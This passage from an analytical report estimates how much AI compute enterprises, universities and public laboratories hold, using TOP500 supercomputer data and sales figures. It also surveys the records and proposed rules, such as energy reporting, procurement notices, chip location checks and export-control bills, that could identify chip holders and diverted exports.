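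The H100e figures could be too high. If half of the GPUs that enterprises bought in 2025 were H100s or H200s, the estimate for that year would fall by up to 30 percent. Higher memory prices could also make the 2026 estimate too high, because each server costs more without containing more GPUs. If every GPU cost as much as IREN's, about $76,000 including ancillary equipment, the right-hand total would be 0.5 to 1.9 million H100e.

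These figures cover a single year's purchases, and enterprises also owned older chips. If two-thirds of their compute was less than a year old at the end of 2025, as in the world's total stock, they owned about 0.4 to 1.4 million H100e by then.

### Estimating it by subtraction

The other approach is to take the mid-tier's compute, excluding CoreWeave's chips, and subtract what the other kinds of owner hold. As before, the other GPU clouds are assumed to own between a third and 70 percent of this non-CoreWeave compute.

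| End of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Mid-tier, excluding CoreWeave | 1.8–3.1 |
| Left after removing the other GPU clouds | 0.5–2.1 |
| Less universities and public laboratories (rough allowance) | 0.1–0.4 |
| **Enterprises** | **0.1–2.0** |

The low end combines the smallest mid-tier with the largest share for GPU clouds, and the high end does the reverse. The range is so wide that it is nearly useless by itself, and the uncertainty about smuggled chips affects it too.

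The bottom of the range must be too low. Tesla alone had 120,000 H100e, and Dell had more than 4,000 AI customers by February 2026. If each of those customers owned the equivalent of one eight-Blackwell server, together they would add 80,000 H100e, not counting anyone who bought from other suppliers.

The top of the range is also doubtful, because it is well above the 1.4 million estimated from server sales. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since Nvidia books its sale of the chips before Dell books its sale of the finished server. Customers outside the hyperscalers accounted for about $20 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2026 under its revised classification, and nearly $30 billion under the earlier one. Even the lower figure would buy roughly a million H100e, so with a month's delay in assembly, the subtraction would include over 300,000 H100e that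 had not yet reached a final owner. Some chips may also belong to small GPU clouds, telecommunications companies or AI startups that Dell wouldn't classify as enterprises.

The same gap appears in 2026. Nvidia's customers outside Hyperscale bought about 6 million H100e in the three quarters to October, and GPU clouds probably took 3 to 4.5 million of them. That leaves 1.5 to 3 million for enterprises and everyone else. The full-year estimate from server sales, scaled to the same nine months, is only 0.6 to 2.2 million. Either enterprises bought more than the assumptions about Dell allow, or GPU clouds bought more than 75% of the chips.

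### A range for enterprises

A reasonable range for the end of 2025 is 0.3 to 1.5 million H100e, or 1.5 to 7.5 percent of the world total. This range stays close to the estimate from server sales but allows for some error in the guesses about Dell. Both approaches use Epoch AI's prices and Nvidia's sales, so the overlap between their results is only weak confirmation.

Purchases estimated for 2026 would bring the total to roughly 1 to 4.5 million H100e by January 2027. The upper figure is for the case where server prices have not risen and every uncertain input is at its highest, so the true number is probably well below it.

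The estimate for compute that companies own for their own use is the least certain of the three mid-tier classes. The upper end of its 2025 range is five times the lower end, compared with two times for GPU clouds. Public laboratories are easier to estimate because they usually announce their large machines. Dell could narrow the range for companies considerably by publishing the split that Clarke declined to give.

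## What universities and public laboratories own

Many public laboratories submit their large machines to a public ranking, so it is possible to count their chips machine by machine. The 21 machines in the table below together had about 200,000 H100e in November 2026, roughly a fifth of what Oracle owns at Stargate Abilene. University clusters are much harder to count, but including them probably wouldn't change this comparison much.

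### From cores to chips

The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile it, give each machine's chip type and total number of "cores", but not its number of GPUs. The total counts both ordinary processor cores and the GPUs' multiprocessors, the blocks of circuits that make up a GPU (The Next Platform, 2025). Dividing the total by the combined number of cores and multiprocessors per chip therefore gives the number of chips.

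El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 11,340,000 cores. It uses AMD's MI300A, which combines 24 processor cores and 228 GPU blocks:

11,340,000 ÷ (24 + 228) = 45,000 chips

AMD rates the MI300A at a peak of 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion:

45,000 × (1,961 ÷ 1,979) = about 44,600 H100e

The same division gives a whole number for every applicable machine in the table, which suggests that the method gives real chip counts. But an operator can run the benchmark on only part of a machine, so some counts may be too low, probably including the one for Japan's ABCI 3.0.

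### The largest public machines in operation

Three counts come from other sources. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) gives a calculated figure of roughly 4,030 GPUs for Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak* gives 2,688 NVIDIA chips for Tara, at Argonne National Laboratory. The count for South Korea's Hangang is estimated by dividing its benchmark score, from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), by the score per chip of JUPITER, a German machine that uses the same chip.

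The other counts use core totals from the June 2026 list. They should still be close, because TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the top ten had not changed and only 27 of the 500 machines were new.

| Machine | Place | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 0.85 | 54,000 |
| El Capitan | Livermore, US | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 44,600 |
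| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 23,500 |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 10,400 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 10,400 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | About 4,030 AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 10,100 |
| Hangang | South Korea | About 8,100 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 8,100 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 7,400 |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 | Bristol, UK | 5,040 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Tuolumne | Livermore, US | 4,608 AMD MI300A | 0.99 | 4,600 |
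| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 4,400 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Kashiwa, Japan | 3,328 Nvidia H200 | 1 | 3,300 |
| Shaheen III | Jeddah, Saudi Arabia | 2,816 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 2,800 |
| CEA-HE | Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 2,688 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 2,700 |
| Tara | Argonne, US | 2,688 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 2,700 |
| Venado | Los Alamos, US | 2,360 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 2,400 |
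| Perlmutter | Berkeley, US | 7,168 Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 2,300 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 11,664 AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 2,300 |
| ABCI-Q | Tsukuba, Japan | 2,020 Nvidia H100 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Daedalus | Athens, Greece | 2,016 Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Nano 4 | Taiwan | 1,760 Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1,800 |
| **Total** | | | | **about 201,000** |

Aurora and El Capitan make up almost half of the total, and the US Department of Energy's eight machines make up nearly two-thirds. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing program, has about 37,000 H100e across five machines (JUPITER, MareNostrum 5, Leonardo, LUMI and Daedalus), most of it in JUPITER.

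The table leaves out corporate supercomputers, some of which are larger than most public ones. The Italian oil company Eni has two machines in the top ten. By the same method, the newer one has 13,736 MI300As, or about 13,600 H100e, which would put it fourth in the table.

### Why the 64-bit ranking is a poor guide

A circuit that multiplies 64-bit numbers takes up far more of a chip than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers, so chip designers have to decide how much room to give each kind. Older supercomputer chips favor the 64-bit arithmetic used in physical simulations, while the newest AI chips strongly favor 8-bit arithmetic.

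| Machine | 64-bit peak (exaflops) | 8-bit peak (exaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 2.06 | 14.7 | 7 |
| El Capitan | 2.82 | 88 | 31 |
| Lux | 0.317 | 20 | 63 |

Lux entered the November TOP500 list at number 14, with about a sixth of Frontier's benchmark score. But it has a third more 8-bit computing power than Frontier, with about a tenth as many GPUs. A government that used the ranking to decide which machines to switch off first would wrongly start with Frontier.

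Frontier's figure is low partly because the table compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, while Frontier's MI250X chips run at the same speed in both. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, Frontier would equal about 15,000 H100s, twice the number in the table.

The difference is largest for machines that have no GPUs. LineShine, in Shenzhen, has led the ranking since June 2026 using only CPUs. It reached 7.92 exaflops on a separate benchmark that allows lower precision (TOP500, 2026). That equals the theoretical 8-bit peak of about 4,000 H100s, though the comparison somewhat understates LineShine because its speed was measured. Japan's Fugaku, still ninth on the list, also uses only CPUs, and its successor isn't in operation yet. Neither machine adds to the H100e total, because Epoch AI counts only AI chips.

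Announcements of AI supercomputers can instead overstate their computing power. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports a claim of 2,200 exaflops for two planned machines at Argonne with 110,000 Blackwell GPUs in total, and notes that the figure almost certainly refers to very low-precision arithmetic. That is 20 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per GPU, about four times the 8-bit peak implied by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 H100e per Blackwell. Dividing the 2,200 exaflops by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 1.1 million H100e, whereas Epoch AI's factor gives 275,000.

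### Machines that are not fully running

The US Department of Energy announced several partnerships with Nvidia and AMD in 2025. The partnerships have so far produced Lux, Tara, and Minerva, which is a small Argonne system with 64 B200s. The larger Nvidia machines are late or still lack financing.

| Machine | Place | Planned size | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne, US | 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e | Announced in October 2025, no sign of operation |
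| Equinox | Argonne, US | 10,000 Blackwells, or 25,000 H100e | Due in the first half of 2026, operation unconfirmed |
| Doudna | Berkeley, US | No usable figure | Full system due in late 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, US | No usable figure | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Horizon | Austin, US | No usable figure | Open to early users |
| HammerHAI | Stuttgart, Germany | Perhaps 750 Blackwells, or 1,900 H100e | Planned |

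Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* said construction of Equinox would begin immediately, and NVIDIA (2025) expected it to be available by the middle of 2026. The November TOP500 list gives some reason to doubt it was running by then. Tom's Hardware reports that the number of machines scoring at least 100 petaflops rose from 25 to 27 after June, and the two additions were Hangang and Lux. A South Korean cluster of 4,096 B200s scored 137 petaflops, so a machine with 10,000 of them should score well over 300. However, operators don't have to submit their machines, so Equinox could be running without being listed.

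Solstice looks further from completion. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build a center with 100,000 GPUs (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The laboratory estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment over 18 months. Smith doesn't name Solstice, but the site, number of GPUs and Nvidia's role match, so this is probably the same project or its replacement. The center would have more computing power than all 21 machines in the first table combined.

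Berkeley Lab has received a test system for Doudna, its next main machine. The lab lists 144 Blackwell GPUs for the test system, or about 360 H100e. The figure for HammerHAI is a guess based on the peak AI inference (running finished models) performance that HPE advertises, which is more than 15 exaflops. If HPE measures this as Nvidia did for the Argonne machines, it corresponds to about 750 GPUs. The €55 million budget is consistent with a machine of roughly that size.

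### Universities and shared facilities

Universities and public laboratories are hard to separate. The University of Bristol hosts Isambard-AI, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology hosts Shaheen III. The June TOP500 list classes these two machines and Leonardo as academic, and most of the others in the table as research. The three academic machines together have about 12,000 H100e, or 6 percent of the total.

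American universities also run machines that researchers across the country can use. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) describes Horizon, the new machine at the University of Texas at Austin, as the country's most powerful academic supercomputer. It opened to its first users in November with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. If Horizon has about as many GPUs as Lux and they are similarly fast, it will add some 10,000 H100e once it is in full service.

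In October, Georgia Tech opened a lower-profile machine, Nexus, to researchers nationwide (Georgia Tech, 2026). It also has NSF support, and Georgia Tech built it with the University of Illinois. Nexus combines traditional supercomputing with cloud-style services, but a university still runs it. In New York, several universities share a facility called Empire AI.

Counting programs that hand out computing time as separate owners can count the same chips twice. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives researchers access to machines and cloud services that other organizations provide. Likewise, GPUs that a researcher rents from Microsoft or CoreWeave with a university grant already count under the cloud company.

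Ownership is also a poor guide to how much compute an individual academic can use. Perlmutter, the current main machine at the Berkeley center that will run Doudna, has about two-thirds of an A100 (0.2 H100e) for each of the center's more than 11,000 users. Users take turns, so one team can have hundreds of GPUs for a few hours, but nobody can keep them for months as a frontier lab can.

Ordinary campus clusters are the hardest part of the research sector to count. A machine needed 2.857 petaflops to get onto the November list, which takes about 70 H100-class GPUs. Many universities could reach that, but they would have to interrupt researchers' work to run the benchmark, which may not be worth it for a place near the bottom of the list. Some public laboratories also publish too little for anyone to count their GPUs. The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*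 (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory launched a machine with Nvidia H200s in November but didn't give the number of GPUs in its press release.

### Who owns a machine on a government site

Lux is in a government laboratory, but AMD paid part of its cost. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026), about half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one server running for an hour) go to the Department of Energy's AI program for science, and the rest go to AMD. TechRadar says AMD's half is for sale. The table counts all of Lux as public because Oak Ridge operates it, but only about 5,000 of its 10,100 H100e serve public research.

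Who owns the chips barely affects the total for Lux but would matter a great deal for Solstice. Argonne expects private investors to finance much of its planned center. If they own the chips, a machine of 250,000 H100e on federal land could belong to a GPU cloud, or to a hyperscaler if Oracle buys the chips. Depending on the contract, the compute held by public laboratories could more than double or stay the same.

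The table leaves out a South Korean cluster of 4,096 B200s because its TOP500 entry doesn't make clear who owns it. The cluster's name includes the initials of a government agency, NIPA, but the entry lists the site as NHN Cloud, a commercial provider. At about 10,200 H100e, it would be the largest public machine in Asia if NIPA owned it.

Even specialist reporters can misidentify a machine's owner. The Next Platform wrote that Dell had built a machine called Maximus for a US government contractor of the same name. But the machine's TOP500 entry links to Core42, a cloud company, and the June 2026 list gives Core42 as the site of a second Maximus machine in the same city, Buffalo. The contractor is therefore probably unconnected to either machine.

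### What the list leaves out

The TOP500 is useful for estimating what laboratories own but nearly useless for hyperscalers and GPU clouds, because submission is voluntary and commercial AI companies have mostly not taken part. Microsoft had one machine among the 38 largest in June, with 14,400 H100s. IREN alone plans to install more than five times as many newer GPUs for Microsoft in Texas.

The TOP500 list also omits some research machines. The Next Platform says that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois have kept machines off it. NCSA (2026) has since announced that it is joining the Schmidt Science Computing Network to expand its computing for science, so the gap in American coverage may be growing. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that China was known to have several exascale machines (capable of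 at least one exaflop) that it did not submit. China's LineShine appeared on the list in June 2026, but TOP500 noted in November that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

Intelligence agencies and armed forces may have machines whose existence they don't disclose. This is another gap, because there is no good basis for estimating how much compute these machines contain. Some of the work done on El Capitan, Tuolumne and Venado is also secret, but their size is public. They belong to laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal.

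This gap is less serious for the mid-tier total than for the research sector. Epoch AI's world total already includes any chips that Nvidia sold for secret machines, although an estimate made by subtraction may count them under enterprises or GPU clouds. The world total would exclude only chips that an agency designs itself or buys from a supplier outside Epoch AI's dataset.

### An estimate for the whole research sector

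The benchmark scores on the list allow a rough estimate of the smaller machines' compute. All 500 machines scored a combined 19.57 exaflops in November. Subtracting the machines in the table, the largest machines without GPUs, and the company machines among June's top 38 leaves about 5.4 exaflops. If all of that came from GPUs like JUPITER's, it would equal about 130,000 H100e. But 209 of the 500 machines have no accelerators, and companies own many of the others, so research institutions might own 30,000 to 100,000 H100e of this remainder.

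Any figure for clusters outside the list is a guess. If 1,000 universities and institutes each had 100 H100e, the equivalent of five servers with eight Blackwells each, they would have 100,000 in total. A range of 20,000 to 200,000 also allows for Horizon, Nexus and some classified machines.

| Research sector, end of 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Machines in the table | about 200,000 |
| Smaller machines on the TOP500 list | 30,000–100,000 |
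| Machines not on the list | 20,000–200,000 |
| **Total** | **about 250,000–500,000** |

The sector was slightly smaller at the end of 2025. Without Lux, Hangang, Tara and Daedalus, the machines in the table had about 178,000 H100e. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 million seems reasonable for the whole sector, or 1 to 2 percent of the world total. This falls within the rough allowance of 0.1 to 0.4 million used earlier to estimate what enterprises own.

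Epoch AI's world total excludes some of this compute, namely Aurora's Intel chips and any chips in Frontier and Perlmutter sold before 2022. The overlap between the research sector and the mid-tier total at the end of 2025 was therefore probably closer to 0.15 to 0.35 million H100e.

The sector's share is falling quickly. The total for the machines in the table grew by about 13 percent in 2026, far more slowly than the world's stock. If the stock reaches 40 to 60 million H100e, the whole research sector will have about 0.4 to 1.3 percent of it. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the record low number of new supercomputers to shortages of memory and other components, as hyperscalers buy most of the supply.

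The top of the range for all the world's universities and public laboratories combined is about half of what Oracle has at a single commercial campus, Abilene. ITPro puts Abilene and Colossus 2 together at 2,120,369 H100e in November 2026, of which about 1.02 million are at Abilene.

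## How the holders can be found, and where records fail

Finding the owners of AI chips means learning that a holder exists, how many chips it has, and where those chips are now. A record that helps with one of these may not help with the others. Anyone can look up Lambda, but its GPUs can't be counted from public information. With Megaspeed, a GPU cloud in Singapore, the difficulty is locating the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press investigation which found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

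Outside researchers have to rely on what companies and governments publish. A government can also demand invoices, loan documents and power contracts, so it could find many holders that no public list includes.

### Sales ledgers

Nearly every AI chip is first recorded in a chipmaker's sales ledger. But when Nvidia sells to a server maker, its ledger lists the server maker as the buyer, and the final buyer appears only in the server maker's or a reseller's records. Tracing a hospital's GPUs may therefore require records from all three companies. Dell's records would probably help most with enterprises and universities, since it has more than 7,500 AI customers. Even the sale of one server with eight Blackwell GPUs (20 H100e) produces an invoice with the buyer, quantity and delivery address. These invoices aren't public, though, and they don't show whether a server has moved since delivery.

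Sellers inspect some installations. Epoch AI recounts a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that it was properly installed. The order was about 2,400 H100e, far more than most universities own. Epoch counts it among the alleged smuggling cases, so the visit apparently didn't stop the chips from going to China.

Export licences, which governments already hold, are a second kind of sales record. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Epoch AI's Chinese total has no such breakdown by company. However, a licence shows only that a sale was permitted. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, so treating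 the licences as a list of holdings would have credited Tencent with 150,000 chips it didn't have. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

### Securities filings and loans

Listed companies' accounts provide the best public evidence on the largest GPU clouds. They identify the company and often its main sites, but they give a chip count only when the company thinks investors need one. CoreWeave published its GPU count when it went public and has mostly reported megawatts since. Among the three GPU clouds with usable figures, the smallest fleet disclosed directly is IREN's, at 23,000 GPUs in late 2025. A bank could own as many without mentioning them, because they would be a minor asset on its balance sheet.

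Loan records can reveal more, because companies often borrow against their chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that even a cluster wholly owned by a technology company may serve as collateral. A lender wants to know what it could seize, so its files probably list the equipment and the building. In the United States, lenders usually also file a public notice under the borrower's name to protect their claim. That notice can describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets", so it may show only that a company has borrowed. The register won't include a university that pays for its machine from a grant, but it has no minimum loan size, so it could include a startup with a few hundred financed GPUs.

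### Leases, grid connections and energy reports

A data-center landlord knows its tenants and how much power each has contracted for, and a grid company knows the load at each site. Neither needs to know how many chips there are, but an investigator could estimate the number from the power. These contracts are mostly private. Some grid operators do announce large new loads, and Epoch AI has used announcements from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. A new 50 MW installation is hard to connect without leaving a record, whereas a rack of 72 Blackwells draws about 150 kW and can go into an existing hall without a new connection.

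The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive reaches much smaller sites than these announcements do. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power have had to report their energy use to an EU database. About 240 B200s, or 600 H100e, would reach that threshold on their own. One eight-GPU server in a university basement uses 17 kW and would fall far below it unless the building housed enough other equipment.

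The rule was designed to track energy use and doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers. A bank's data center with no GPUs would have to report, while an AI startup that rents part of a large hall would appear only as part of the operator's figures. The EU also keeps the data for individual sites confidential, publishing only totals, and exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. The database gives a European regulator a good list of buildings to ask about, but it doesn't identify who owns the chips inside them.

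### Satellite images and permits

Outside researchers can find the largest sites for themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center research describes how it starts from news, permits and existing databases, then searches satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment:

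IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates a data center's power use from its cooling capacity, allowing for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it once mistook condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic 1.5 GW. It now expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

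To convert a facility's power into H100e, Epoch AI also has to know which chips it contains, because compute per megawatt varies so much between chip generations. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it infers the chip type from what the owner was buying at the time, so the method works poorly when the owner is unknown.

Air-quality permits help identify owners because diesel backup generators normally require them. The application may include blueprints and the owner's name, but plans change after companies file them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues against relying only on permits and company publications, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

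Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the project tracked 13 American sites, with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, when it launched in November 2025. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 6 November was 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent.

Coverage of the mid-tier is probably well below that average. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and warns that many data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. A 100 MW data center filled with Blackwells would have about as much compute as Tesla reported for its entire training fleet. Satellite images can reveal a large CoreWeave or IREN campus, but they are unlikely to identify a company's server room or a small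 cloud in a shared building. Epoch AI sometimes can't tell who uses a building even after analyzing it thoroughly.

### Public procurement

Purchases by universities and public laboratories are the best documented because they spend public money. Public bodies in the EU generally have to advertise supply contracts above a threshold of roughly €140,000 to €220,000, depending on the buyer. One server with eight Blackwells costs about $400,000, so even a purchase that small, equivalent to 20 H100e, should normally produce a public notice. The notice names the buyer and usually gives the value and technical requirements.

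Purchasing records are incomplete. A university may order through a general purchasing agreement that covers many kinds of equipment, and a private American university doesn't have to follow public procurement rules when it spends its own funds. Donated machines and partnerships such as Lux, which AMD partly paid for, may not look like ordinary purchases either. But a large public machine is hard to miss, because the laboratory normally announces it and then keeps it in the same building for years.

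### Location checks by the chip

The other records show where a chip was when somebody last wrote its location down. A chip can also help to show where it is now. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply:

maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, but they give a region rather than an address and don't show who owns the chip.

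Querying chips remotely could locate a single GPU, which no other remote method can do. It works only if the chip is online and nobody has copied the secret key that identifies it. A chip that stops responding may have been moved, or it may have failed or lost its connection, so someone still has to go and look.

Some chip-tracking technology is now entering use. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that GPU clouds outside the United States will have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show US government auditors where the processors are. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The requirement would not cover an American university or a European carmaker that runs its own chips.

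### Which rules are in force

Most of the rules that would help find mid-tier holders are proposals, and several concern China rather than chip ownership in general.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would help to find |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-center energy reporting | Law, with reports due since 2024 | Data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power |
| US rule on renting restricted chips abroad | Interim rule, issued 16 November 2026 | Chinese developers that use overseas clouds |
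| US customer identification for cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, not final by mid-2025 | Foreign customers of American clouds |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, cleared for inclusion in the defense package | Advanced chips exported from the United States |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bill, cleared for inclusion in the same package | Exports to China and Chinese use of chips abroad |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Bill, passed by the Senate in May 2026 | Diverted chips, through paid informants |
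| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement | Company policy, announced 30 November 2026 | Chips in GPU clouds outside the United States |

The Chip Security Act is the main location-verification bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. That version would have Commerce require location checks, make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, and order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate then put the bill into its version of the annual defense package, The Korea Times reported in November in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

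On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defense package, according to Eastland. It had not become law at that point, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defense package every year for more than half a century. The bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than a regular count, which would be easier for owners but would give less warning when chips move. Neither would cover chips that stay in the United States, which presumably include most of CoreWeave's.

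Customer-identification rules would identify the users of compute rather than its owners. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers verify who their foreign customers are and report when one of them trained a large AI model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* later argued that the US government can't know how Chinese companies use compute without a similar rule. Lau and colleagues describe the interim rule of November 2026 as closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through overseas data centers. Providers can refuse those customers only if they know who they are, so the interim rule may push them toward identity checks.

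The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report export violations. It still needed a House vote when the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced that the Senate had passed it. Informants could help because employees who install servers know things that no filing contains.

### How easily each kind of holder can be found

The ratings below are judgments about what an outside researcher can learn from public records. They include the largest owners for comparison.

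| Holder class | That it exists | How many chips it has | Where they are now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers and frontier labs | Good: there are few, and all are well known | Fair: analysts track their purchases | Fair: satellite images show the largest campuses |
| Listed GPU clouds | Good: they publish accounts | Fair: most report power or revenue instead of chips | Fair: large sites are visible, leased halls are not |
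| Private GPU clouds | Fair: market research covers dozens but misses small ones | Poor: few publish any usable figure | Poor: many rent space in shared buildings |
| Enterprises | Poor: most have no reason to announce that they own GPUs | Poor: Tesla is a rare exception | Poor: GPUs sit among ordinary servers |
| Public laboratories | Good: budgets and rankings name them, apart from secret sites | Good for large machines | Good: large machines rarely move |
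| Universities | Fair: easy to list, but not all own GPUs | Poor for ordinary campus clusters | Fair: usually on campus or at a shared facility |
| Chinese owners | Fair: the large companies are known | Poor: public estimates mostly stop at the national total | Poor: few of their sites have been studied |

A public laboratory with 2,000 H100e is therefore easier to find than a company with 20,000. Any rule that relied on public records would burden laboratories most, though they hold only 1 or 2 percent of the world's AI compute.

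Access to the sellers' books would greatly improve a government's results for enterprises. They buy from established server makers, so the government could probably identify most of them and estimate their purchases within months. Results for private GPU clouds would also improve, but less reliably, because these companies are more likely to buy through several companies or move equipment between countries. For both groups, locating the equipment would remain harder than identifying the holders or estimating their purchases.

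### Where the records break down

An investigator who follows a chip from Nvidia to a server maker, a reseller and then a small cloud needs four accurate records, and cannot trace the chip past the first one that is missing or false. Distributors may also hold stock for months, so some chips have no final owner yet.

Resale makes a chip maker's sales records out of date, even when the first sale was honest. A GPU cloud that replaces its H100s with Blackwells can sell the old chips, perhaps to a startup in another country, and the maker's records will still list the GPU cloud as the holder. This is a small problem while two-thirds of the world's AI chips are less than a year old, but it will grow as the large fleets from 2024 and 2025 reach the second-hand market.

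Companies that own chips often lease space in someone else's building. Core Scientific's buildings contain CoreWeave's GPUs, so a permit in Core Scientific's name shows the site's power but not who owns the chips. Smaller tenants are even harder to identify, because a dozen of them may share one hall, one grid connection and one set of cooling towers.

Small clouds that operate in several countries are hard to trace. Megaspeed was based in Singapore, had data centers in Malaysia and bought chips from an American company, so authorities in each country could see only part of its business. Public datasets don't fill the gap, since Epoch AI's ownership estimates record who controls the chips but not which country they are in.

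Diverted exports are the worst case because somebody has falsified the records on purpose. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes an indictment that accuses four people of using a Florida real-estate company as a front to export about 400 A100s, equal to roughly 126 H100e. Police stopped two further shipments. If the allegations are true, investigators found a flow far too small to see by satellite, but it took a criminal investigation, which can't be repeated for every buyer.

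### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025, with a median of 660,000. It made the estimate in two ways, because a smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate buyer and then reach somebody in China.

In the first approach, Epoch AI started with known allegations of diversion, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that left their buyer but never reached China, then scaled the result up for undiscovered cases. Its median assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted compute. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

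That calculation depends most on the detection rate. If 130,000 H100e of the alleged compute reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent would imply a total of 520,000. At 10 percent the total would be 1.3 million, and at 80 percent about 160,000. Epoch AI gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note, and it says the evidence isn't enough to determine where in the range the true rate falls.

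The second approach estimates sales within China:

chips sold = number of dealers × chips per dealer

Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. It assumed that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for a few months of 2025 when the United States had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. It then raised the total to include chips that buyers import themselves, since dealers probably handle only about 82 percent of the chips. This approach gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

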